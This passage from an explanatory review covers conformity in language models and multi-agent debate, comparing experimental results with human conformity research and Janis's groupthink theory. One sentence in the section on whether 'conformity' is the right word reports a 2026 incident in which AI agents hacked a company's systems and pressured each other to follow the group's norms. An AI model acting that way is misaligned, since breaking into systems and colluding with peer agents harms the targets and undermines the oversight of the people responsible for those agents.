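Copies of one model therefore deserve far less deference than the same number of independent people. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) gives a formula for agents that estimate a quantity. If the correlation between their errors is ρ, m agents carry as much information as m / (1 + ρ(m − 1)) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, four agents carry as much information as 1.6 independent ones, and no number of agents carries more than two independent ones would.

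In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), copies of one model were all wrong together far more often than they would have been if their errors were independent, mostly because some cases were hard for all of them. Hard cases also lead people to make errors together, so human agreement isn't fully independent either. People tend to overlook this and treat agreement between connected sources as independent confirmation. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites several studies of this habit, called "correlation neglect". A model makes the same mistake when it treats agreement among four copies as four independent confirmations.

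### How models weigh their peers' answers

Much of models' conformity looks like weighing evidence. Zhu and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B conformed most in the subjects where its knowledge was weakest. In Rajasekaran and Vasileiou's test, frontier models moved towards plausible words and almost never towards ones that changed the sentence's meaning. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) reports that 23 models treated a peer's stated reason as evidence but became more resistant when a peer merely claimed to be confident.

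In the same test, one correct peer among wrong ones lowered conformity by 7.5 percentage points on the MMLU exam questions and 16.0 on the obscure facts in SimpleQA. The paper attributes this to what the dissenter said rather than to the break in unanimity. But Asch's subjects conformed less when there was a dissenter, even when he was wrong. The finding about confidence is less secure, because confident participants had more influence in Zhu and colleagues' earlier experiment.

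Hu and Qu's experiment shows how loosely models can judge what counts as evidence. They tested six open-weight models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered a multiple-choice question, read six lines that all asserted the same wrong answer, and answered again. The wrong answer was the one the model had rated second best. The table gives the share of initially correct answers that became wrong.

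| What the model read before answering again | Correct answers that became wrong |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six assertions with no speaker | 66.5% |
| Six assertions from "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on | 57.4% |
| Six assertions from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

The models changed their answers even without peers, and attributing the assertions to numbered people made them slightly less persuasive. Attributing them to an expert panel made them more persuasive, but so did presenting them as a retrieved reference, which involved no person. With the wrong answer presented that way, Hu and Qu found that the models changed their answers at a rate of 80.4%.

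Hu and Qu suggest that the models respond to anything that reads like evidence, whether or not anyone appears to be speaking. In a smaller test with two of the models, they varied only a short phrase that said where the assertions came from. The models yielded at rates between 85% and 99% when the phrase named a person, a database, an expert or a retrieved reference, and at a rate of 52% when it called the same text an unrelated random string. The drop only partly supports their reading, because a model that weighed evidence properly would have ignored the random string.

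These models also accounted poorly for the number of sources. A single unattributed line changed 91.6% of correct answers, while one named speaker changed 51.3%. Six named speakers changed 62.7%, fewer than the 74.7% changed by six copies of the unattributed line. In the Bayesian example, six independent witnesses should be overwhelmingly more persuasive than one, and a line repeated six times should be no more persuasive than the same line once. Repeating the line did not make it more persuasive to the models, and seems to have made it less so.

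Models also showed no sign of giving other AIs' answers less weight because AIs are alike. In Soffer and colleagues' experiment, an all-AI majority led models to the wrong answer on 17.4% of questions, compared with 11.8% for an all-human majority. By the reasoning in the example, models should have yielded less to the AI majority, unless they had reason to think that the AI participants were more accurate, and the prompt gave them none.

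### Named votes and secret ballots

If a model treated its peers' answers purely as evidence, its own answer wouldn't depend on who could see it. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) used this idea to separate normative influence from informational influence in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*. They gave models a question with no right answer, so the peers' answers couldn't be evidence of one, and varied the social setting.

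In their scenario, the model takes part in a meeting of 20 people that will vote on whether to display a banana or an apple in a room. According to the prompt, the model privately prefers one fruit, say the apple, and the colleagues it has asked all prefer the banana. In one version the ballot is secret, and in another everyone will see the model's name beside its vote. The conformity rate is the share of votes for the colleagues' fruit, averaged over prompts with the two fruits swapped. Some models go along with their colleagues even in secret, so Bito et al. measure normative influence as the increase in the conformity rate from the secret to the named ballot.

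With four colleagues against them, all of the six models except GPT-5.1 and Llama-3.1-8B yielded more when the ballot was named. Five of the six yielded more when the prompt for the named ballot said the vote would count in the model's performance review than when it said the vote would not count, and GPT-5.1 yielded much more. Four models also yielded more when told they would keep working with the same colleagues. One of the other two, Llama-3.1-70B, couldn't show an increase because it had already yielded every time.

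To test informational influence, Bito and colleagues varied whether the peers had seen the room and noted its wall colour and lighting. Five models yielded more to peers who had seen it. Llama-3.1-8B didn't respond to this cue or to any of the earlier social cues.

They also tried to give one speaker influence by showing the model a record of earlier meetings in which large majorities had voted for that speaker's proposals. Four of the six models then followed that speaker more readily on the fruit. Three models extended some of this influence to a different speaker who wore the same colour of shirt. Shirt colour is irrelevant to fruit, so this is hard to explain as weighing evidence. It is easier to explain as imitation of people, who also transfer status in this way.

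People have written a great deal about meetings, colleagues and performance reviews. A model that continues such a scene the way a person would act in it will sometimes go along with the group, even though it has no career that a bad review could damage. This is a plausible explanation of Bito and colleagues' results, though they didn't test it against the alternatives. Training for approval could also make a model sensitive to the words "performance review".

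The evidence is weaker than the number of models suggests. Bito and colleagues ran each prompt 120 times, but they set five of the six models to give nearly the same answer every time, so the repetitions add little. The fruit vote is the only decision the paper describes. The prompt had assigned the model the preference it gave up, and letting colleagues have the fruit they want is also polite.

### Private answers before and after

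An older paper, *Persona Inconstancy in Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration* (Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney, 2024), tested whether agents change only what they say in front of others. The researchers gave copies of GPT-3.5-Turbo different nationalities and had them discuss questions from international opinion polls in groups of five. Each agent answered privately before and after the discussion, much as people might in an experiment on public compliance and private acceptance.

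In debates that began with one agent disagreeing with the other four, 46% of the dissenters changed their private answer, and 88% of those who changed moved to the answer the group had settled on. This looks like private acceptance, though some of the dissenters would probably have changed without any opposition. Among agents in the majority, 31% also changed their answers, as did 15% of agents in groups that had agreed from the start.

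Other dissenters kept their private answer but voiced a different one during the debate. The paper's text puts the rate at about half, but its table gives 73%. Baltaji and colleagues interpret this as peer pressure, as when a human subject agrees with a group aloud but not in private. But the same table gives a rate of 84% for agents whose whole group had started out agreeing with them. Fear of the majority can hardly explain the switching in those groups, since the agents had no one opposing them, and GPT-3.5 was simply bad at sticking to a position.

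The agent that spoke first also sometimes dropped its opinion before the discussion began, after reading which nationalities would take part. It had no peer answers to treat as evidence yet, though it could guess at them. In the collaborative version, an agent began speaking as a nationality other than its assigned one about once in 200 messages. This suggests that the agents were improvising a scene, and that some of what looks like yielding was a failure to stay in character.

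"Private" also means less for a model than for a person. The other agents don't receive the agent's second private answer, but the agent still bases that answer on the discussion. The agent has no belief stored elsewhere that an experimenter could compare with what it says.

### Conformity and pleasing the user

Developers make a chat assistant in two main stages. They first train a base model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing. They then tune it to follow instructions, partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers and training makes it more likely to give the kind they prefer. People tend to like agreement, so researchers usually suspect that the second stage causes sycophancy, a model's tendency to side with its user even when that makes its answers less accurate.

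A sycophantic model gives up a correct answer because the user disputes it, and a conforming model does so because its peers dispute it. If both behaviors come from training to please people, base models should yield much less than the tuned versions. Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, tested this on four families of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and found that the base models yielded more.

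Kumarappan and Mujoo used exam questions on history, government and philosophy that a model could answer alone with more than 80% confidence. They then gave the model three other models' arguments for a wrong answer. They call the rate at which a model gives in its "yield", and measure it as the share of questions on which the model's internal state just before it answers is closer to the typical state for the wrong answer than to the typical state for the right answer.

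The researchers compared the base and tuned versions of each model family in three set-ups, using questions both versions could answer correctly. In 10 of the 12 comparisons, the base model yielded at least as much as the tuned one. The largest drop after tuning that they highlight was in Qwen, when the prompt presented the peers' arguments as the model's own earlier messages. The base version yielded on 92.0% of questions and the tuned version on 37.9%.

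So training to please users can't be the main cause of yielding to peers, at least in models of this size. It may still increase sycophancy towards users, which Kumarappan and Mujoo didn't test when they compared base and tuned versions. They cite a formal argument by Itai Shapira and colleagues that human feedback amplifies an agreeable tendency already present in the base model.

The base models' yielding fits the imitation explanation but doesn't prove it. A base model predicts how a text will continue. If the text says that three models agree on A, and then reads "The correct answer is", A is a likely next word whether or not it is true. A model could have learned this from text in which people defer to each other, or from documents that tend to be internally consistent. A decisive test would need models trained on different text.

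Kumarappan and Mujoo also varied where the wrong answer came from. Chat models receive text marked as coming from the user, the model itself or an outside tool. These are the yields for the tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B.

| Source of the wrong answer | Yield |
|---|---|
| Three anonymous arguments in the user's message | 35.8% |
| The user alone, insisting angrily | 44.0% |
| Three named peers in the user's message, plus a sentence saying they all agree | 75.8% |
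| The same peers in the model's own earlier messages | 97.8% |
| The same peers in a tool's output | 98.0% |

When the user's message contained only the peers' anonymous arguments, the yield was 35.8%. It rose to 81.0% when Kumarappan and Mujoo added a sentence saying that all three peers agreed. That sentence comes from the user, so some of this apparent conformity could be deference to the user. But without that sentence, the yield was still 70.3% when the same arguments appeared in the model's own messages and 81.3% when they came from a tool. Deference to the user doesn't explain why the arguments worked better outside the user's message.

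The effect of the closing sentence's wording partly fits evidence-weighing. When the sentence appeared below three visible arguments, the model yielded on 82.3% of questions with "3 out of 3 sources" but only 64.8% with "100 out of 100 sources". The model apparently discounted a claim that didn't match the number of arguments shown. But it still yielded on 54.5% of questions with "4 out of 3 sources", which is impossible.

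In other models too, giving in to users and giving in to peers are separate tendencies. The tuned version of Gemma-2-9B yielded to an insistent user on 51.4% of questions, but to three named peers on only 15.2%. Mistral-7B yielded more to peers than to users, and Qwen2.5-7B rarely yielded to either. Testing a model only for sycophancy towards users therefore reveals little about how it behaves among other agents.

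### Where in the model the answer changes

Researchers can also look inside a model while it gives in. A language model processes text in a series of layers, 32 of them in Llama-3.1-8B. Each layer passes on a long list of numbers, called activations, which represent what the model has computed so far. The last layer's activations determine the answer.

Researchers use activation patching to find the layer at which a model goes wrong. They first run the model on the question alone, which it answers correctly, and save the activations. They then run it on the same question with the peers' wrong answers included, but replace the activations at one layer with the saved ones. If the model now answers correctly, the peers' answers had already caused the error by that layer. The researchers repeat this for each layer.

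In Llama, replacing the activations at layers 10 to 12 made no difference. The right answer began to recover at layer 14, and replacing the activations at layer 18 or later restored 96.8% of the probability it had lost. Mistral-7B showed the same pattern in nearly the same layers. The sudden start of the recovery is more informative than the 96.8% figure, because a late enough replacement swaps in an almost finished correct answer. The peers' influence reaches the answer in a narrow band of middle layers, through the model's attention mechanism, which carries information from earlier words to later ones.

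Kumarappan and Mujoo also looked for internal features that act as a switch for yielding. They identified the 100 features that changed most under pressure and held them at their normal values. The probability of the peers' wrong answer fell by 21.9 percentage points, but the right answer gained only 3.5. Most of the rest went to the other two wrong answers. Nearly all the effect came from restoring features that the peers had weakened, many of which normally respond to the subject matter. Yielding in this model therefore seems to come more from weaker processing of the question than from a separate tendency to agree.

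On 50 science and mathematics questions, an insistent user affected the answer in the same middle layers. Sycophancy and conformity may share a mechanism, even though different prompts trigger them. These results all come from small models that had to answer immediately, without reasoning first.

Bito and colleagues also measured how the internal activations of Llama-3.1-70B changed when the ballot became public and when the peers had seen the room. In roughly the first 25 layers, the two changes pointed in different directions. Bito and colleagues suggest that normative and informational conformity may have different internal mechanisms, but they describe the analysis as unfinished. Any two sentences with different meanings will change the activations differently, so the result needs a comparison with sentences unrelated to conformity.

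### Is "conformity" the right word?

Rajasekaran and Vasileiou write that social pressure has "no meaningful analog" in language models, and they use "informational" and "normative" only as labels for two kinds of question. Their objection is reasonable. Asch's subjects feared looking foolish in front of people they might meet again on campus, but a model that answers one prompt and keeps no memory of it has no evident stake in being accepted.

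Hu and Qu use "conformity" to describe a pattern of changed answers, but they argue that experiments can easily mistake the effect of repeated text for social influence. If conformity means giving an answer because peers give it, a study should first remove the peers and see how many answers still change. In Hu and Qu's main experiment, the expert panel added 12.9 percentage points to the effect of the bare assertions, and the numbered people added nothing. By that definition, most of the changed answers that such experiments count as conformity in small models don't qualify.

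One argument for applying the word "conformity" to models is that it has never required a wish to be accepted. Deutsch and Gerard counted informational influence as a reason people conform, so a subject who concludes that seven others saw the line better is still conforming. Psychologists also measured conformity by behavior, because people's accounts of their motives were unreliable. Models that yield more in a public vote, or follow a majority called Blue because they are called Blue too, are responding to social cues in the prompt, whatever the cause.

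That seems a good enough reason to keep the word for the behaviour, as long as nobody reads a motive into it. The case against a motive is strongest for a model that answers a single question and then stops. Soffer and colleagues point to a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators reported that the agents called themselves "the swarm" or "the collective" and strongly pressured each other to follow the group's norms. The agents may only have been imitating human groups. But an agent that depends on the same peers for information and help over a long task can lose both by disagreeing with them, even if it feels nothing.

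## Does discussion among agents correct errors or spread them?

Most of the experiments so far used scripted peers and counted how often a model gave up a right answer. In a real discussion, agents can also switch from a wrong answer to a right one. Discussion helps the group if this happens more often than the reverse, and on some problems it helps groups of people a great deal.

### When the truth wins among people

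Peter Wason's selection task is a short logic puzzle that most people get wrong. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other? Many people pick E and 4. The right answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule and nothing behind the 4 could break it.

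David Moshman and Molly Geil (1998) reported in *Collaborative Reasoning* that 9% of students solved a version of this puzzle alone, while 75% of groups of five or six solved it together. Voting could not have produced this, because if each of five people has a 9% chance of being right, a majority will be right less than 1% of the time. Following the best member would not have been enough either, since a group of six would include someone with the answer only about 43% of the time. The study was small, so these chances are rough, but some groups probably worked out an answer that no member had started with.

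In 1986, Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis set out when discussion should correct a group's errors. The members must share a system for judging answers, such as arithmetic or logic, and have enough information between them (groups often fail to pool facts that only one member knows). A member who has the right answer must be able and willing to explain it, and the others must be able to recognise that it is right. Laughlin and Ellis found that one correct member was generally enough for a group to solve a mathematics problem, a pattern psychologists call "truth wins". Answers that are harder to demonstrate need more supporters before the group accepts them.

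Debate among agents could work the same way if a model can tell a right argument from a wrong one when it reads both.

### Debate against a simple vote

In 2023, Yilun Du and colleagues proposed the now standard form of multi-agent debate in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. They tested it with copies of one model and reported better results on arithmetic and other reasoning tasks. Many developers adopted the method.

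But a debate also gives the group several attempts at the question and ends with a vote, so it could beat one agent answering once even if the discussion didn't help. Later researchers therefore compared debate with a vote on the agents' first answers.

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, formed ten different groups of three agents from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and the weaker Mistral-7B. After two rounds of debate, accuracy was lower than in the first vote in all ten groups on common-sense questions, in seven on the MMLU exam questions, and in four on school mathematics problems. Many of the differences were a point or two, which is within the noise for 100 questions. The larger losses came in groups with no strong member, such as two Mistrals and a Llama, whose accuracy fell from 40% to 28% on the exam questions.

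When one agent of each kind debated the exam questions, accuracy rose from 57.8% to 63.4%. GPT-4o-mini, the strongest member, scored 82.6% alone. Discussion closed only about a fifth of that gap, so the group would have done far better to use GPT-4o-mini's answers.

Wynn and colleagues also told the agents that they would receive a payoff for each correct answer and should maximise it, but this did not reduce the number of correct answers the agents abandoned. Franzen and Mader's human participants conformed less when they earned a franc per correct answer, but they could spend that money, whereas the agents could not spend their payoff.

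In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) ran five copies of the same model on seven sets of questions. Averaged over all seven, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72% alone, 77% with a vote on first answers, and 74% after two rounds of debate in which every agent read all the others' answers. After five rounds it scored about 71%. Llama-3.1-8B scored 72% with the vote and 70% with the best form of debate.

Qwen did worse on average with debate than with voting, mainly because of simple arithmetic, where the vote was right 99% of the time and the two-round debate only 76%. On the other six sets, debate and voting both averaged about 73%.

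### Why talking alone may not help

Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical argument for why debate should add so little. In their model, an agent's belief works like an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each possible answer. The agent answers by drawing a ball at random. For each peer's answer it reads, it adds one ball of the matching colour.

Suppose every agent starts with an urn holding three balls for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so each has a 60% chance of answering correctly. An agent then reads five answers, counting its own. On average, three are right and two are wrong. It adds a matching ball for each answer, so its urn now holds, on average, six right balls out of ten, which is still 60%.

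The same holds for any numbers. If an agent has S balls, a share p of them right, and reads n answers from agents who are each right with probability p, its expected share of right balls becomes (pS + pn) / (S + n) = p. Mathematicians use the term martingale for a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. Some groups drift toward the truth and others away from it, but their average chance of being right stays the same, so all the improvement comes from voting.

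The result follows from the assumption that agents only count answers. An agent that could tell a working proof from a faulty one would give more weight to the answer with the working proof, and its chance of being right would rise. The urn model leaves out Laughlin and Ellis's condition that the others can recognise a right answer. The theorem therefore describes what happens when nobody can judge the arguments, and doesn't prove that debate is useless. Only experiments can show whether models can judge them.

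Discussion sometimes seems to make groups less accurate. After five rounds of debate, groups of Qwen agents scored 67% on arithmetic, compared with 81% for a single agent. A drop that large is hard to explain as drift with no tendency toward better or worse answers.

Choi and colleagues also ran a version of the debate that used the answer key to ensure that once an agent gave the right answer, it kept it until the end. Qwen's average after five rounds rose to 83%, compared with 77% for voting. In ordinary debates, then, agents sometimes give the right answer and later abandon it.

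### Thinking again without peers

A vote on first answers is still an imperfect comparison, because an agent in a debate gets a second look at the question and might have changed its answer for that reason alone. Researchers also need a no-peer control, in which the agent reconsiders its answer without reading anyone else's.

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) compared debate with self-correction in groups of ten copies of one model. Each group answered over three rounds and then voted. In the debate version, each agent read its nine peers' answers, their stated confidence and short versions of their reasons. In the self-correction version, each agent saw only its own previous answer. In a third version, each agent read reasons that peers had written about different problems, to test whether extra text in the prompt has an effect regardless of its topic.

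The mathematics problems were school word problems with awkwardly large numbers, and the exam questions came from hard subjects such as college physics and formal logic. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and test | One agent, one attempt | Debate | Unrelated reasons | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 25.6 | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 |
| Ministral-3-8B, mathematics | 24.7 | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 |
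| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 19.7 | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, exams | 57.3 | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 |
| Ministral-3-8B, exams | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, exams | 46.0 | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 |

Qwen's accuracy in mathematics more than doubled between the first two columns, but this doesn't show that debate helped, because the agents did slightly better without any peers. Self-correction beat debate in all six rows, and the gap between debate and the better of the two controls was statistically reliable for Qwen and Ministral, though not for Llama. Debate also used 2 to 3.5 times as many tokens, the words and word fragments that providers charge for.

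The column for unrelated reasons weakens the case for debate. In five of the six rows, agents did better after reading about a different problem than after reading their peers' work on the problem they were solving. The unrelated text was still competent reasoning, so it may have reminded the agents of useful steps, but the relevant reasons should have helped more.

In Ministral's mathematics groups, an agent with a right answer going into the last round had a 70% chance of giving it up, while one with a wrong answer had an 11% chance of correcting it. On a third of all the problems, self-correction produced the right answer and debate did not. In 96% of those cases, at least one agent had been right before the debate, and on average nearly five of the ten had been.

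Some of the paper's other evidence for groupthink is weaker than it sounds. Bertalanič and Fortuna report that agents adopted the most common peer answer up to 85.5% of the time. Their appendices show that, at least in the follow-up experiments, this rate includes every agent whose answer matches the most common one, even if it held that answer from the start. The rate can therefore be high because agents already agree, without any of them yielding to their peers. In a follow-up with Qwen3-8B, a model that reasons at length before answering, it reached 97.4% in a round where only 2.2% of agents changed their answer.

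They also blame conformity for the gap between how often some agent has the right answer and how often the group picks it. But on the exam questions, this gap was wider when agents worked alone. For Llama, it was 24 points after debate and 42 after self-correction, because agents working alone produce more varied answers, including correct ones.

In an early run, the researchers limited each answer to 350 tokens, and by the third round of debate on the exam questions, 82% of Ministral's answers broke off before reaching a conclusion. With a higher limit, the gap between debate and self-correction shrank from 26 points to 3. The researchers kept the low limit for the mathematics runs, but almost all of those answers were complete.

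### Separating second thoughts from peer influence

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, applied the no-peer control to each individual answer. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The copies disagreed on about a fifth of the questions, which left 5,200 individual answers to disputed questions. Each agent then reconsidered its first answer in three separate prompts. One showed nothing from its peers, one showed their answers, and one showed their answers and reasons.

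With no peers, 37% of the answers changed. Without this control, researchers would have attributed many of those changes to social influence. The wording of the request also matters. On another set of questions, GPT-4o changed 16.7% of its answers when asked to "reconsider" and 8.8% when asked to answer again.

Hao and colleagues then looked only at the 3,277 answers that agents had kept when they reconsidered alone. After seeing their peers' answers, the agents switched to a peer's answer in 960 of these cases (29.3%). Of these switches, 349 corrected an error, 295 created one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. Agents gave up about a fifth of the right answers in this set and corrected about a fifth of the wrong ones.

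Another 487 answers changed only when the agents could read their peers' reasons. Of these changes, 146 were corrections and 166 were new errors. If discussion works by letting good arguments win, corrections should have outnumbered new errors in these cases.

On the disputed questions, individual agents' accuracy rose from 36.9% at first to 42.2% after thinking again alone and 45.9% after reading their peers' reasons. But debate did not make the group's decisions more accurate than self-reflection did. Across all 4,900 questions, a vote was right 76.22% of the time on the first answers and 77.35% after self-reflection. It was still right 77.35% of the time after full debate, which used 57% more tokens. An extra correct agent affects a vote only if it changes the majority, and compared with self-reflection, debate changed the result from wrong to right on 107 questions and from right to wrong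 on another 107.

### Truth or headcount?

The test of whether truth wins is what happens when only one agent has the right answer. Hao and colleagues grouped the stable answers by how many of the four peers gave the same answer. The correction percentages include only wrong agents that had at least one correct peer.

| Peers who shared the agent's answer | Right answers lost, seeing answers only | Right answers lost, seeing reasons too | Wrong answers corrected, seeing answers only | Wrong answers corrected, seeing reasons too |
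|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.4% | 95.9% | 60.1% | 75.8% |
| 1 | 41.6% | 61.3% | 47.9% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 22.4% | 24.9% | 34.0% | 43.5% |
| 3 | 6.3% | 6.5% | 18.9% | 14.8% |

When an agent was the only one with the right answer, it nearly always abandoned that answer after reading its peers' reasons, in about 94 of 98 cases. When four agents shared a wrong answer and the fifth was right, each of the four switched to the right answer only 15% of the time, even after reading the fifth agent's reasons. In the human groups that Laughlin and Ellis described, the lone correct member would usually have persuaded the others.

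Whether an answer was correct had some effect, but the number of peers supporting it mattered much more. At the same level of peer support, agents that saw only answers corrected 33% of wrong answers and gave up 24% of right ones.

To measure this more cleanly, Hao and colleagues tested 250 agents that had first answered incorrectly and kept their answer when they reconsidered alone. They showed each agent four made-up peer answers, without reasons, and varied how many were correct.

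| Correct peers out of four | Agents that ended up right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6% |
| 1 | 14.0% |
| 2 | 61.2% |
| 3 | 89.2% |

A single correct peer helped only a little when three others agreed on a wrong answer. The large improvement came when the right answer had as much support as the wrong one. Soffer and colleagues' experiment with allies showed the same tipping pattern, but here the shift helped the agents.

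The first row matters most for errors that a whole group shares. If no member starts out right, these agents almost never find the right answer, because they have no correct answer to adopt from their peers. This was common in the actual debates. Of the wrong agents that kept their answers when they reconsidered alone, 49% had no correct peer, and only 11% faced a correct majority. On the selection task, groups of students who all started out wrong seem to have argued their way to a right answer that was new to all of them. The agent experiment doesn't rule out that agents could do this too, since it showed them no arguments and picked agents that had already failed to correct themselves.

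Another experiment by Hao and colleagues provides some direct evidence on whether models can recognise a bad argument. They told a model that it had previously given the right answer and showed it one peer with a wrong one. They chose questions on which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead, so the rates are high. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer 64% of the time when the peer gave only the answer, 78% when the peer added paragraphs of filler saying that the option fitted the question well, and 87% when the peer gave a plausible but false argument.

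GPT-4o followed filler more often than a plain assertion that the answer was correct (78% against 65%). Qwen3-Plus followed the two about equally often (36% and 38%), and DeepSeek-V4-Flash followed filler half as often as the assertion (12% against 24%). Some models can apparently recognise filler. But the specific false argument misled all three models most often, and a well-meaning but mistaken agent would write that kind of argument.

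### Why the studies disagree

All four studies found that debate seldom beats ways of using the same models that take less compute, but their results differ on whether debate does harm. Wynn and colleagues found that agents changed from right to wrong answers more often than from wrong to right. Hao and colleagues found that when agents saw their peers' answers, corrections were at least as common as new errors in all eight combinations of model and test. Only the largest of the eight samples was big enough to make the difference convincing.

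Much of this conflict may come from the choice of questions. Suppose 80 of 100 answers start out right, and discussion overturns 10% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. Discussion then creates eight errors and corrects six, even though wrong answers were three times as likely to change. Wynn and colleagues counted changes on all questions, including the many that their stronger agents got right at first. Hao and colleagues counted them only on disputed questions, where most first answers were wrong, so there was more to correct. Wynn and colleagues also had no control without peers, so agents would probably have made some of the changes, in both directions, without any discussion.

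The type of task should also matter. Laughlin and Ellis's theory predicts that discussion helps most when a solution can be checked, and Wynn and colleagues saw their best results in mathematics, where debate raised accuracy in six of ten groups. But Choi and colleagues found that debate lowered accuracy on the same kind of school problems, from 94% to 89% for Qwen and from 87% to 79% for Llama. One possible reason is that a vote among five copies of a fairly good model is already hard to improve on, while a vote among three unequal models leaves more room for improvement. Another is that a model can check a calculation only if it can do the calculation itself, and small models often can't.

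Models differ a great deal, so a result for one is weak evidence about another. On common-sense questions, debate hurt every group that Wynn and colleagues tested, but Choi and colleagues found that it raised Qwen's score from 83% to 86% and lowered Llama's. When Hao and colleagues asked newer models, each working alone, to reconsider disputed MMLU-Pro questions, Qwen3-Plus changed 74% of its answers and DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed only 12%.

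Debate did beat self-correction in a few comparisons. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's follow-up with Qwen3-8B, debate scored 90% on the exam questions and self-correction 87%. A mixed group of Llama and Ministral models scored 62% in mathematics with debate and 50% without it, though the same group did worse with debate on the exams. These results come from single runs of 100 questions, so the difference for Qwen3-8B is only three questions. It remains possible that models gain more from debate when they reason at length or make different mistakes from one another. None of the four studies tested debate among the leading models of autumn 2026.

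Better models may also disagree less, which leaves fewer questions to debate. Five copies of DeepSeek-V4-Flash disagreed on only 141 of the 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions, compared with 1,048 for GPT-4o. Hao and colleagues sent only disputed questions to discussion, which is a sensible way to save money but leaves out questions on which every agent gives the same wrong answer. Their counts imply that the five copies of GPT-4o did this on about 560 questions, roughly half of all the errors that remained after the debate.

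## What is groupthink, and do human or AI groups show it?

The agents in those debates received a complete question, often with a list of possible answers. A committee has to work out its own options, collect facts that different members hold, and decide when it has looked hard enough. Irving Janis's theory of groupthink tries to explain why capable people in close-knit groups often do this badly.

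Janis published the theory in a 1972 book, which he revised in 1982. He modelled the name on words like "doublethink" in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. He defined groupthink as "a deterioration of mental efficiency, reality testing, and moral judgment" caused by pressures inside the group, so the theory was always meant to explain moral failures as well as practical ones.

### From a close-knit group to a bad decision

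Janis described groupthink as a chain of causes, which *Beyond Fiasco* (Aldag and Fuller, 1993) lays out step by step. The chain starts with cohesion, the members' attachment to the group and to each other. Janis thought cohesion was necessary for groupthink but not sufficient.

The risk of groupthink rises if the group is cut off from outsiders, has a leader who pushes his own preference, lacks a set procedure for examining options, or consists of people with the same background and ideology. Stress raises the risk further, such as when the group faces a serious threat and sees little hope of a better plan than the leader's, when it has recently failed, or when every option seems morally wrong.

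Under these conditions, members start to seek agreement for its own sake. Janis listed eight symptoms.

| Symptom | What members do |
|---|---|
| Illusion of invulnerability | Feel that nothing can go badly wrong, and take bigger risks |
| Belief in the group's morality | Assume their cause is good and stop asking about consequences |
| Collective rationalisation | Explain away warnings |
| Stereotypes of outsiders | See opponents as weak, stupid or evil |
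| Self-censorship | Keep their doubts to themselves |
| Illusion of unanimity | Take silence for agreement |
| Pressure on dissenters | Treat objections as disloyalty |
| Mindguards | Appoint themselves to keep unwelcome information away from the group |

The symptoms lead to seven defects in how the group decides. It considers too few options and too few of its own objectives. It doesn't re-examine the option it prefers or the ones it has rejected. It searches poorly for information, favours evidence that supports its choice, and makes no backup plan. The group may still reach a good outcome by luck, but it is less likely to.

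Janis's leading case was the Bay of Pigs. In April 1961, the United States landed a force of Cuban exiles in Cuba to overthrow Fidel Castro, whose army defeated them within three days. President Kennedy had inherited the plan from the Eisenhower administration. In Janis's account, he and his advisers accepted it from the CIA with hardly any criticism. They assumed, without questioning the CIA, that Castro's air force was ineffective and his army weak. Senator William Fulbright objected, but the group ignored him and went on believing the plan was moral. Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on Kennedy's staff, also had doubts, but he played them down.

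Eighteen months later, largely the same people dealt with the Cuban missile crisis, which Janis considered a model of careful deliberation. This comparison is the most persuasive part of his case, because incompetence can't explain the first decision if the same people made the second one well. But the first decision had ended in a humiliating failure, which might have made anyone more careful.

### How groupthink differs from Asch's conformity

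Asch's subjects faced a question they could easily answer alone, and he recorded whether they gave up their answer. Groupthink concerns how a group reaches an answer, such as which options it considers and which facts it looks for. A group can suffer from it even if no member changes their mind, for example when everyone likes the plan from the beginning and nobody looks for its faults.

Conformity can still be part of groupthink. Schlesinger's silence resembles the behaviour of Asch's subjects who knew the right answer but went along with the group to avoid standing out. In 1989, Clark McCauley re-examined Janis's cases to see whether members had privately accepted the group's decision or had only gone along with it in public. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) reports that McCauley found public compliance in two of six groupthink decisions, the Bay of Pigs and the escalation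 of the Vietnam War. In the other four, members apparently believed in the decision. Private acceptance is harder to fix, because members have no hidden doubts for a good chairman to draw out.

Conformity and groupthink also need different measurements. Researchers can measure conformity by checking each answer individually, but to detect groupthink they have to know what the group failed to consider.

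### What the historical cases show

Janis first compared four disastrous decisions by American leaders with two good ones, and later added the Watergate cover-up. These cases can't give the theory much support, because he built it from them. He added two of the conditions, similar ideology and stress from external threats, after studying Watergate. He also knew how every decision had turned out, and Aldag and Fuller cite evidence that people who hear of a bad outcome infer that a bad process led to it. Anyone who looks for eight symptoms in a famous fiasco will probably find a few. Aldag later wrote in The Psychologist that Janis apparently considered experiments and surveys "rather sterile and artificial".

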